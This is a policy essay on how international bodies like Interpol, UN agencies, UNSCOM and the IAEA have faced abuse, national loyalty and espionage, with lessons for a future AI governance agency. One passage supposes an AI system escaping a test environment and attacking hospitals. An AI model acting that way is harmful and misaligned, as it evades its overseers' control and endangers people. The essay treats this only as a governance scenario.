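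An Interpol spokesperson told Tatlow that data rules forbid publishing figures by country, and that confidentiality about restrictions preserves police cooperation and avoids politicization. The first reason is unconvincing, because a national total does not identify anyone. The second resembles WHO's reason for thanking China in January 2020. Interpol needs Russian and Turkish police to keep sharing information about traffickers and terrorists, so it has a motive to keep quiet about their abuses. Without the figures, a judge or border officer who receives a request cannot find out how often that country's requests fail.

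Reviewers also have less control over some other channels. During the restrictions, the Russian bureau used Interpol's messaging system to ask Turkey about Gleb Karakulov, a defector from Putin's security service, and received detailed information. INTERPOL (2026) announced that members had voted unanimously in late 2026 to make permanent the Silver Notice, a new request to trace a suspect's assets. Ben Keith, a lawyer Tatlow interviewed, welcomed it as a tool against crime but warned that it has fewer checks than a Red Notice and that banks may freeze accounts long before anyone corrects a mistake.

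The United States added its own protection in December 2021, when Congress put the main provisions of a bill called the TRAP Act into the annual defence law. American agencies may not extradite anyone solely on the basis of a Red Notice or diffusion, and the State and Justice Departments must report on abuse and press Interpol for reform. The extradition ban changed little, because extradition from the United States already required a treaty request and a court hearing, and it does not cover immigration detention, where American officers have held asylum seekers partly because of foreign notices. But any country can pass a similar law without waiting for 195 others to agree, and the law can protect people even when Interpol's reviewers make a mistake.

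### Alerts about AI labs and researchers

Members of an AI body might want a similar system of alerts. A government could report that a foreign lab had hidden a serious accident, or that a researcher who had moved abroad had stolen a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Such reports could be true and urgent, but governments could also use them to drive customers from a competitor or punish an engineer for changing employers. A rule like Article 3 would offer limited protection, because stealing trade secrets is an ordinary crime, and nearly every accusation against a frontier lab would concern an American or Chinese company and so be partly political.

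The body could reduce the harm by sending technical warnings immediately and holding back any allegation against a lab or a person until independent reviewers had heard from the accused. If an AI system had escaped a test environment and was attacking hospitals, other countries would need to know within hours how it worked and how to block it, but they could wait to learn whom to blame. Some technical warnings would still identify the lab, which could lose contracts over a false one before the correction arrived. The body could keep arrest requests out of the system, since governments already have extradition treaties for those.

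Interpol's experience also suggests that an AI governance body should publish how many alerts each member files and how many fail review. Governments could then be more suspicious of alerts from a member whose alerts often fail, even if the body depended too much on that member to punish it. The United States and China would probably both resist this, because each would expect to file many of the alerts. Without these figures, governments would be in the same position as the Moroccan police in July 2021, who had a request from China but no figures on how often such requests were abusive.

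## National loyalty among the heads and staff of UN agencies

China removed Interpol's president in 2018 by detaining him on a trip home. Most governments have gentler ways to influence their nationals at international organizations, such as the prospect of a good job afterwards. Some officials also agree with their governments. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN officials to take instructions from governments, but it does not settle whether anyone can be impartial between their own country and its rivals. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and the UN Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, argued publicly about that question in 1960 and 1961.

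### Khrushchev and Hammarskjöld

The dispute began in the Congo. In July 1960 the Security Council authorized Hammarskjöld to send troops to help the newly independent government. In September the Congolese president and the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, dismissed each other. Andrew Cordier, the American temporarily in charge of the UN mission, then closed the airports and the national radio station. This hurt Lumumba, whom the Soviet Union supported, more than the president, who could broadcast from across the river.

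Khrushchev proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral states. The United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960) records his argument that whoever carries out a resolution also has to interpret it, and that people interpret according to their convictions. He conceded that Western governments would never trust a communist Secretary-General, and asked why communist governments should then trust a man whom the West defended so vigorously.

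He had been blunter with Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nine days earlier. According to the *Conversation Record of N.S. Khrushchev with G.A. Nasser in New York* (1960), he asked who would command the international force that the United States wanted to create after disarmament. If it was Hammarskjöld, he said, the Soviet Union would rather live with the threat of missiles. A government that distrusts the head of an AI agency could likewise prefer to leave a rival's AI systems unchecked rather than let inspectors into its own labs.

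Critics objected that three executives would paralyse the UN. Khrushchev replied that the executives would have to find decisions that suited all three groups. In the Congo, there may have been no decision that suited all three. The radio station, for example, would have stayed closed while the executives argued over whether to reopen it, which would have hurt Lumumba.

Hammarskjöld answered in a lecture at Oxford in May 1961, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (Hammarskjöld, 1961). He began with Khrushchev's remark to an American journalist that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". He accepted that officials have sympathies and ideals, and asked only that they keep these from influencing what they do, as judges must.

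Hammarskjöld also thought a Secretary-General could stay neutral while carrying out controversial tasks. Member states often agree on a vague resolution because they cannot agree on a precise one, and leave the Secretary-General to fill in the details. The Congo resolution required him to consult the government, which then split into rival camps with different foreign backers. He argued that he had no right to abandon a task because it had become controversial. But he could limit his personal discretion by relying on the Charter and past resolutions, reporting back to the member states, and consulting committees of the governments most concerned.

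Hammarskjöld concluded that if integrity brought an official into conflict with some interest, this was "a sign of his neutrality". But a biased official could say the same. A more informative test would be whether an official's decisions went against each major power at some point. Hammarskjöld's record on that test is mixed. In 1956 he carried out the General Assembly's demand that Britain, France and Israel withdraw from Egypt, but the United States had supported the demand. Several of his closest advisers on the Congo were also American, so Khrushchev had some reason to complain about them.

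The Soviet Union had voted to appoint Hammarskjöld in 1953 and to reappoint him in 1957. After he died in a plane crash in September 1961, it accepted U Thant of Burma, a neutral country, as his successor and dropped the three-person proposal.

### Loyalty screening and secondment

Both superpowers tried to control their own nationals on the UN staff. In 1952 a federal grand jury and a Senate subcommittee questioned American employees of the UN about communism. Trygve Lie, Hammarskjöld's predecessor, dismissed some who had invoked their right not to incriminate themselves.

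President Truman's *Executive Order 10422* (January 1953) required an FBI investigation of every American on the UN's internationally recruited staff. American loyalty boards then told the Secretary-General whether there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person" to the US government. "Sympathetic association" with a group the Attorney General had listed as subversive could count against someone.

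The boards' findings were advisory and employees could ask for a hearing, so the Secretary-General formally kept the decision. But the order revived much of a proposal that most UN members had rejected in 1945, which would have given governments a say in the hiring of their nationals. Hammarskjöld held that dismissing someone on a government's mere suspicion, without seeing the evidence, would amount to taking instructions from that government.

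About 20 of the dismissed Americans appealed to the UN's staff tribunal in July 1953, according to the newspaper report *Appeals By American Employees*, and eleven won. The screening continued for three more decades. In *David Ozonoff, Plaintiff, Appellee, v. William P. Berzak, et al* (1984), the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit held that terms of the order violated freedom of speech when the government applied them to WHO job applicants.

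The Soviet Union relied on secondment, calling its officials home after a few years, so Moscow decided their next job. Hammarskjöld thought some secondment was useful but warned that the secretariat could hardly remain international if seconded officials made up more than about a third of its staff. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Facing Budget Crisis at Start of 41st Session* reported in 1986 that Communist governments violated UN principles by refusing to let their nationals stay permanently, but that the secretariat put up with it.

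Arkady Shevchenko, the most senior Soviet official at the UN until he defected in 1978, wrote of its oath of independence: "Every Soviet national who takes the organization's oath must commit perjury" (quoted in The New York Times' *Spying at the U.N*, 1985). Candidates had to promise to serve Soviet interests before Moscow put them forward. In 1985 Senator William Roth said that a forthcoming Senate Intelligence Committee report would identify 200 of the UN's 800 Soviet employees as spies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *200 Soviets on U.N. Staff Are Spies, Report to Say* (1985). Both men were hostile to the Soviet Union, but Moscow's control over the careers of Soviet staff is not in dispute.

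The UN sometimes enforced that control. Vladimir Yakimetz was a Soviet translator who became a UN programme officer. The ICJ, the UN's main court, recorded that his appointment described him as "on secondment" from his government. He sought asylum in the United States in February 1983, and the UN let his contract expire that December. In 1987 the court let stand a tribunal ruling against him. Yakimetz had cut his ties to his government, as the Charter's drafters might have wished, but he lost his job partly because of those ties. The tribunal became stricter in 1990, when it ruled for three Chinese employees because the UN had not shown that their secondments were genuine.

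Ukraine's objection to the Russian nominee on the UN AI Panel rests on a similar suspicion about careers that depend on the state.

### Chinese nationals in senior posts

By March 2020, Chinese nationals led four of the UN's fifteen specialized agencies, the largely self-governing bodies that include WHO and UNESCO. Lam and Fung (2020), in *China already leads 4 of the 15 U.N. specialized agencies*, identify the four as the aviation agency ICAO, the telecommunications agency ITU, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). No other country had nationals leading more than one.

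China won the top posts at four UN agencies in different ways. At the ITU and ICAO, it put forward people who had already worked there for years. UNIDO was easier to win because the United States, which left in 1996, and several other Western countries were no longer members. The 2019 FAO election was closely contested and caused the most suspicion. China cancelled a debt owed by Cameroon a month before Cameroon's candidate withdrew. American officials said that China had threatened to cut off key exports from Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay unless they supported its candidate, Qu Dongyu.

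The timing of the debt relief does not prove a bargain. Qu won 108 votes, against 71 for a French candidate and 12 for a Georgian, so he would still have won by 25 if all the opposing votes had gone to one candidate.

China then sought to lead a fifth agency, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which runs international systems for patents and trademarks. Its nominee, Wang Binying, had worked at WIPO since the 1990s. The United States campaigned against her, mainly because of China's record on intellectual property. In March 2020 WIPO's coordination committee chose Daren Tang of Singapore by 55 votes to 28. The United States judged Wang more by her nationality than by her own record, a position close to Khrushchev's view that nobody is neutral.

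China has since lost three of the four posts. An American now leads the ITU, a Colombian leads ICAO and a German leads UNIDO. *People's Republic of China (PRC) Representation in International Organizations* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) compiled for Congress, shows that Qu still headed FAO as of April 2026 and Li Junhua headed the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA). Chinese nationals were deputies at the UN Development Programme (UNDP), UNIDO and WIPO. They had no top posts at WHO, UNICEF, the World Food Programme or the ITU's general secretariat.

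The list is 29 pages long partly because it includes minor positions, such as an Oxford professor's seat on an advisory board. It also groups career UN staff with former government officials, whom Hammarskjöld would have kept separate. Xu Haoliang, the deputy at UNDP, has worked for the UN since 1994, while Li came from the Chinese foreign ministry and Qu was a vice-minister. Officials like Li and Qu have closer ties to the state and more reason to worry about its opinion of them, but that alone does not show that they follow its orders.

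There is direct evidence of divided loyalty at DESA. Wu Hongbo, who led the department until 2017, later said on Chinese television that Chinese officials at the UN would "undoubtedly defend our country's interests" where China's sovereignty and security were at stake (quoted in Lam and Fung). He described having UN security officers remove the Uyghur activist Dolkun Isa from a forum on indigenous peoples in April 2017. Interpol deleted its Red Notice for Isa the following year. Wu's statement is hard to reconcile with Article 100.

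Money can extend this influence. Lam and Fung report that China was the only contributor to the UN Peace and Development Trust Fund and that Chinese officials held four of the five seats on its steering committee. DESA helps manage the fund. But the Secretary-General does not always give China the posts it wants. In 2019 Guterres appointed an Egyptian to lead the UN drugs and crime office instead of Beijing's nominee, a former Hong Kong police chief.

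### The ITU under Zhao Houlin

Zhao Houlin joined the ITU's staff in 1986 and led the agency from 2015 to 2022. He ran unopposed in 2014, and 176 of the 178 states voting re-elected him in 2018, so most Western governments must have supported him.

Zhao could decide what to say in public and which agreements to sign. In 2017 he signed an agreement for the ITU to cooperate with China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. In April 2019, while the United States was urging its allies to exclude the Chinese manufacturer Huawei from new mobile networks, he told reporters that there was no proof of the security allegations and that a blacklist was unfair. The United States had published little evidence, but buyers may reasonably avoid a supplier because of what its government could force it to do later, and the head of the ITU had no need to defend a company from his own country.

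Zhao had little control over the ITU's technical standards. Governments and companies submit drafts to study groups, which usually approve them by consensus, and a separately elected director oversees the work. During Zhao's tenure, that director was Chaesub Lee of South Korea.

In September 2019 Huawei and Chinese state bodies proposed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) a redesign of the internet's basic protocols called "New IP". They said existing protocols would not cope with uses such as remote surgery and holographic calls. Western governments and many engineers feared that the design would help network operators identify users and cut them off, and thought the matter belonged to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the current protocols. The proposal had not won agreement by the end of 2020, when a Chinese national still led the ITU.

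Chinese companies had more success with facial recognition. ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and others drafted ITU specifications for facial recognition and camera surveillance, and study groups approved some of them. The standards are voluntary, but developing countries often adopt ITU standards as national policy, which can favour the companies that wrote them. Western companies participated less because they do much of their standards work elsewhere.

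Chinese companies can make the same proposals under the ITU's current American head. If an AI body set standards this way, a government worried about Chinese influence would gain more by sending engineers to the drafting groups than by campaigning over the leader's nationality.

### ICAO under Fang Liu

Fang Liu, a former Chinese aviation official, was ICAO's secretary-general from 2015 to 2021. The most familiar complaint about her tenure concerns Taiwan, which manages a busy airspace but is not a member. In 2013, the president of ICAO's Council, its board of 36 states, invited Taiwan to the assembly as his guest. Taiwan received no invitation in 2016, after it elected a government that Beijing disliked. Liu was secretary-general by then, but the Council's president was Nigerian. China's influence over other members explains this exclusion at least as well as Liu's nationality does, as at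 WHO.

In January 2020, ICAO's secretariat used the agency's Twitter account to block researchers and congressional staff who had asked whether the agency would include Taiwan in its COVID-19 planning. ICAO said it was protecting itself from misleading and offensive posts, but some of the people it blocked had only asked a question. No public evidence shows that Secretary General Fang Liu ordered the blocks, but she was responsible for them as head of the staff.

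Liu's handling of a cyberattack raises the most serious doubt about her own judgment. In 2016 hackers whom security researchers linked to China broke into ICAO's network. Canada's public broadcaster, CBC, obtained internal documents and reported in 2019 that Liu had shelved recommendations to investigate IT staff suspected of hiding evidence of the attack. ICAO said it knew of no serious consequences for its partners. Liu may have been protecting the agency's reputation, as managers of any nationality do, but an outside investigator would have removed the suspicion that she was protecting China.

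An AI agency would need a rule for such cases because its files could include the security plans of frontier labs. If hackers from the agency head's home country stole those plans, the head should not be able to stop the investigation.

### Western posts and Chinese dues

Chinese diplomats can reply that Western states have long treated senior posts as their own. In March 2020, nationals of Western countries led five of the fifteen specialized agencies, although only about a seventh of UN members belong to the Western regional group. Every president of the World Bank has been American and every head of the IMF European.

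By custom, some senior posts in the UN secretariat also go to nationals of particular countries. From 2007 to at least 2025, French nationals headed peacekeeping, British nationals headed humanitarian affairs, Americans headed political affairs and Chinese nationals headed the Department of Economic and Social Affairs. The General Assembly resolved in 1992 that, as a general rule, no one should succeed a compatriot in a senior post. In 1980, however, it had let Soviet bloc countries keep lower-level posts in a similar way, through a resolution under which a vacant fixed-term post could pass to another national of the same country. *The Many Ways the U.N. Serves the USSR*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, criticized that resolution.

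China can also point to its dues, which are about a fifth of the UN's regular budget. The secretariat calculates how many of certain professional posts each country should have. It distributes 40 percent of them equally among members, 5 percent by population and 55 percent by dues. This formula gives China about 12 percent of the posts, including roughly 11 percentage points for its dues. In recent years its nationals have held far fewer, and the UN has classed it as under-represented.

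This weakens the claim that Chinese officials have taken over the UN, but it does not address the complaint about Wu, because a country can have too few nationals on the staff and still expect improper loyalty from those it has. Filling the gap with officials on loan from Chinese ministries would make the loyalty problem worse, but openly recruiting Chinese specialists on permanent contracts might not.

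### Choosing the next Secretary-General

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and as of 4 December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor to recommend to the General Assembly. The Council holds secret straw polls in which its 15 members mark each candidate "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed" (Xinhua, *Security Council holds 8th straw poll on candidates for next UN chief*, 2026). To win the Council's recommendation, a candidate needs nine votes in favour and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. In some rounds these five use ballots of a different colour, which shows how many of them object but not which ones.

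All eight candidates for UN secretary-general faced potential vetoes on 20 November, according to Arete News' *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (2026). The table shows the leading results of the tenth poll, held on 30 November, as reported in ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

| Candidate | Country | In favour | Against | Permanent members against |
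|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan | Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh | United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett | Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi | Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan would have enough votes without the veto. Nusseibeh faces a veto and is one vote short. Human rights groups also oppose her because her government is accused of backing a paramilitary force in Sudan's civil war, which it denies, according to Reuters' *Nusseibeh gains ground but UN chief race remains deadlocked* (2026).

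Hammarskjöld defended the permanent members' veto over the appointment of the Secretary-General. He argued that because the Secretary-General has political duties, the major powers should all accept the person at the start and then leave them alone. That independence has been harder to secure, because a Secretary-General usually wants a second term. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other 14 members of the Security Council supported him. The prospect of such a veto gives each permanent member influence throughout the first term.

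If the United States and China each had a veto over the head of an AI agency, neither would have to accept someone it considered a rival's agent. But the two countries might also leave the post empty, or fill it with whichever candidate they objected to least. That could be tolerable in an agency that publishes annual reports, but not in one whose head must decide within days whether to warn governments about a dangerous model.

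UN officials have been drafting contingency plans that include appointing an acting chief or extending Guterres's term, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026). Some diplomats expect an under-secretary-general to take over as caretaker. Several under-secretaries-general hold posts that customarily go to nationals of the Security Council's permanent members, who by convention do not become Secretary-General.

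## Inspectors accused of spying or bias: Iraq and Iran

Inspectors enter weapons plants and laboratories, where they can see secrets unrelated to their task, while officials at a headquarters mostly handle papers that governments have chosen to send them. An AI body with real powers would send inspectors into data centres and frontier labs. Iraq and Iran have both accused inspectors of serving their enemies. Iraq accused a UN commission in the 1990s and was at least partly right. Iran now accuses the IAEA and its director-general, Rafael Grossi, who is also a candidate to succeed Guterres.

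### Borrowed staff and borrowed intelligence

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. UNSCOM could inspect any site at any time, but it had no regular budget. Governments seconded and paid almost all its headquarters staff and inspectors, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM. A former UNSCOM spokesman recalled in a UN oral history that UN funds paid only for support staff. The United States lent a U-2 surveillance plane, and Germany provided helicopter support.

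This arrangement put inspectors in Iraq within weeks. Many governments sent their best specialists, at least in the early years, and only a few states had anyone who had made such weapons.

Iraq hid its biological weapons programme until 1995 and destroyed other weapons in secret, so inspectors could not check its figures. They turned from verifying declarations to detective work, which required help from intelligence services. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that in 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried radio scanners that recorded the coded messages of Saddam Hussein's security forces, and that UNSCOM sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. TIME reported that Scott Ritter, an American inspector, had persuaded Israel's Mossad to supply the scanners.

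According to a press report archived by Global Policy Forum, Ritter said that the United States took over the eavesdropping in April 1998 with the approval of UNSCOM's Australian chairman, Richard Butler. By July, American agencies could listen from outside Iraq. They gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. UNSCOM had asked for help with a legitimate task, but the intercepts reportedly also helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq that December.

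### The antennas in the camera relays

Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, described a second operation, which UNSCOM had not approved. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives. Inside the stations they hid antennas that could pick up the Iraqi army's microwave messages, and they placed some stations near important military communication links.

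These messages were mostly about ordinary army business. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi corps. According to Gellman's sources, American agencies did not tell Butler or his Swedish predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, about the operation, but the CIA told Duelfer so that headquarters would not interfere. Officials had considered the risk that exposure might discredit arms inspections in general, and judged discovery unlikely enough to go ahead.

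The account relies on anonymous officials and documents. Ekeus doubted it because Iraqi technicians regularly took the stations apart and should have noticed extra antennas. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny it, and a White House spokesman told CBS News (*Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*) that everything the United States had done was in support of UNSCOM. But officials declined to repeat their categorical denial in January 1999 that anyone on the UN teams had worked as an American agent. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that the administration had confirmed the scanner operation, so Iraq's complaint about espionage does not depend on the antennas.

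A leak does not make an inspector's findings false. A review panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim concluded in March 1999 that inspectors had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's banned weapons programmes, though 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. Iraq also complained that inspectors would always ask for more, so that sanctions would never end. This accusation of bias had some merit, because inspectors wanted Iraq to prove that it had nothing left, which is nearly impossible, and American-led searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. But Iraq's earlier lies explain the inspectors' suspicion at least as well as American influence does.

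### New rules for a new commission

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix of Sweden. UNMOVIC's rules largely followed the panel's recommendations in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999). The panel had advised the UN to employ inspectors directly wherever it could, bind them by Article 100 of the Charter and limit the use of government-paid staff.

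UNMOVIC hired its headquarters staff on UN contracts and trained a reserve of inspectors from more than 50 countries. It bought its own equipment and commercial satellite pictures with a share of Iraq's oil revenue. Governments could give it intelligence only through the chairman or one designated office, and could receive none in return.

The rules had drawbacks. UNMOVIC conceded that some governments may have withheld information because they got no feedback. It kept only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff, and the Washington Institute, an American think tank, reported pressure on Blix over staffing. UNMOVIC's commissioners advised its chairman and, like the members of the UN AI Panel, served as individuals, but some still expressed their governments' views.

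UNMOVIC could not enter Iraq until November 2002, and Iraq resumed work on banned missiles during the four years without inspectors. UNMOVIC then carried out 731 inspections in under four months and did not find the stockpiles that the United States and Britain said existed. Its independence is easier to believe because these results disappointed the United States, the most powerful member of the Security Council, but they did not prevent the US invasion. An AI body could likewise earn a reputation for honesty and still fail to persuade a government that trusts its own intelligence agencies more.

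### Iran's charge that the reports were slanted

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-state board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check that the country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later. Iran accused the agency of siding with the West and giving Israel a justification for the bombing, according to Reuters' *Iran Enacts Law Suspending Cooperation with UN Nuclear Watchdog* (2025).

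Iran's parliament voted 221 to none to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, according to Shafaq News' *Iran approves law to halt IAEA cooperation* (2025). The law took effect on 2 July and made resuming cooperation conditional on guarantees for Iran's sovereignty and for the security of its nuclear sites and scientists. Parliament's stated reason, quoted in JURIST's *Iran to cooperate with UN nuclear watchdog despite security concerns*, was that the agency "plays a role in preparing for war and aggression". Iran's Supreme National Security Council now decides whether any inspection may take place.

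Iranian officials make several separate complaints about slant:

- Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that Grossi had suppressed a 2015 acknowledgement that old questions about Iran's programme were settled, as the Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA* recounts.
- President Masoud Pezeshkian complained of "inaccurate reports" and of the agency's failure to condemn the strikes, Rudaw reported.
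- Iran has long objected that the agency relied on documents supplied by Israel, an enemy that has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The last complaint is the most serious, because whoever supplies the tips can decide which country the inspectors look at. The agency's best reply is that it checked the documents' claims. Its inspectors found uranium particles at undeclared Iranian sites in 2019 and 2020, and Iran did not explain them credibly. This is also a reply to Araghchi, because a 2015 decision could not settle questions raised by evidence that inspectors collected later.

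In his May 2025 report, Grossi also stated, in Iran's favour, that the agency had no credible indication of a continuing, undeclared weapons programme. After the strikes began, he repeated publicly that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Iranian officials replied that he should have emphasised this sooner. Their criticism of his emphasis is fair, but a report written to please Israel would be very unlikely to include that statement.

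The finding of a breach came from the governments on the board, which voted 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions. These governments have no duty to be neutral, and they had asked Grossi for the report they voted on. Iran can reasonably suspect that Western governments chose the timing. Replacing the director-general would not remove that suspicion, because it concerns the board.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) named Israel and the United States as participants in the strikes and repeated Grossi's view that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. It called Iran's suspension of cooperation "deeply regrettable" but used no such words about the two attackers, a difference that a reader in Tehran could notice. Grossi's candidacy for Secretary-General adds to the doubt about neutrality because the United States could veto him, although Argentina nominated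 him only after the strikes.

### Iran's charge that information leaked

The public evidence is much weaker for the separate claim that inspectors passed secrets to Israel. Iranian media reported in June 2025 that captured Israeli documents showed the agency giving Israel scientists' names. Outsiders have not been able to check the documents.

The IAEA has admitted only one incident, and it was minor. After visiting the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 14 May 2025, inspectors took to Vienna some pages describing its interior that they should have left at the site. The IAEA said that this was an oversight, that the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security, and that it returned them on 26 May. Iran withdrew its acceptance of the two inspectors, which the agency called unjustified. Iran's anger is understandable because the United States bombed Fordow that June,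 but nobody has shown that the pages reached a foreign government.

There is firmer evidence of a leak to Iran. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) reports that the IAEA obtained what it considered conclusive proof that Iran had acquired the agency's confidential documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask.

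Iran has a better argument, which holds even if every inspector is loyal to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency reports to its member states, including the United States, and journalists regularly see its confidential reports within days. If Iran disclosed where it had moved its enriched uranium and the location appeared in a report, Iran's attackers would know where to strike.

### Where the dispute stands

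The agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances, although inspectors can adapt their methods to its security concerns. The agency itself chose to withdraw its inspectors at the end of June 2025 because of the danger. In August, Iran proposed considering each visit to an undamaged site separately. The two sides agreed on a procedure in Cairo on 9 September, but Iran declared it terminated after the board passed another critical resolution in November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

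By February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, but it wrote that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (PBS, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). A second war began on 28 February and again hit nuclear sites (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In a June report to members, seen by the Associated Press, the agency said it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" in Iran (*UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, 2026).

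Inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle remained. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that they were blaming the victim for the aggressor's acts, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). An Iranian foreign ministry spokesman called the agency's reports one-sided but said Iran would meet its obligations as long as it remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026).

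IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent just before the first strikes. By the agency's measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. Nobody outside Iran can now confirm where the uranium is, including the governments that bombed the sites to stop Iran from building a weapon.

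### Rules on refusal, access and secrecy

The IAEA and the OPCW, the chemical weapons body, both have rules to reassure a state that is about to admit inspectors. The main rules are in their treaties and standard agreements.

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a named inspector | A state may object when the agency proposes someone, or later | A state may reject a name within 30 days of acknowledging the list, or object later |
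| Limit on refusal | The director-general may take repeated refusals that impede inspections to the board | A state may not remove someone from a team after notice of an inspection; the director-general may take obstructive refusals to the executive council |
| Managed access | Under an additional protocol, a state may shield commercial or weapons-related secrets if inspectors can still reach a credible conclusion | In a surprise inspection, a state may cover equipment, log off computers and limit what sample tests reveal, but must try to satisfy inspectors by other means |
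| Secrecy | Staff may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information | Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave; the director-general may waive immunity for serious breaches |

Managed access protects against leaks but does little to prevent biased findings. Both bodies try to prevent those through staff independence and second opinions, for instance by sending coded samples to more than one laboratory. A right to refuse inspectors could in principle help with both problems, because a state can turn away anyone it suspects of spying or bias.

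A state can also weaken an inspection, without openly ending it, by rejecting some of the inspectors. In 1997 Iraq barred American inspectors, although the Security Council had given it no right to choose inspectors by nationality. UNSCOM withdrew nearly everyone in protest, and inspections stopped for about a week. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors after Western states criticized it at the agency's board. Grossi said they were about a third of the core group of experts on Iran.

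Iran still accepted 122 inspectors in 2025, but that number overstates its cooperation because an agency cannot quickly replace the few people who know a country's enrichment plants. The formal limit on refusals is weak in practice because the board can complain but cannot make a state issue a visa.

### An inspector inside an AI lab

Stolen AI secrets would be more useful to a rival than stolen nuclear secrets. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company to Pakistan, which then needed years to build working machines. A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would have the finished product, and anyone with enough suitable chips could run it at once. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on a thumb-sized drive. UNSCOM operated for years with foreign agents on its teams, but a lab could lose its lead through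 a single stolen copy, and the thief could remove the lab's safeguards.

The body would therefore have to assume that one of its inspectors might be disloyal. Most checks do not require a copy of the weights, so inspectors could use a new form of managed access. They would put test questions to a model on the lab's own computers, under supervision and without storage devices, and take away only the scores. This would also let the lab cheat, for example by presenting a safer model than the one it uses, so inspectors would need a way to confirm which model they were testing.

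Even if a lab insisted on keeping all outsiders away from its model weights, its own employees would still have access to them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cited a RAND assessment that no AI company then had security likely to stop insider threats. If that is still true of a lab, a few supervised inspectors would add little danger, and an inspection of its security might reduce it.

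The right to refuse inspectors would create a harder problem. The United States would probably reject Chinese inspectors for American labs, and China would probably reject American inspectors for its own. This would protect each country's secrets, but each would have to accept reports on its rival from teams that included none of its own nationals. Inspectors from other countries could replace them, but few would have the necessary skills.

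Belfield suggests responding to such distrust by starting with limited checks and expanding them over time. The IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but most states now accept much more intrusive inspections. An AI agency could first check whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, then try remote monitoring that needs few inspectors, and only later send people into data centres.

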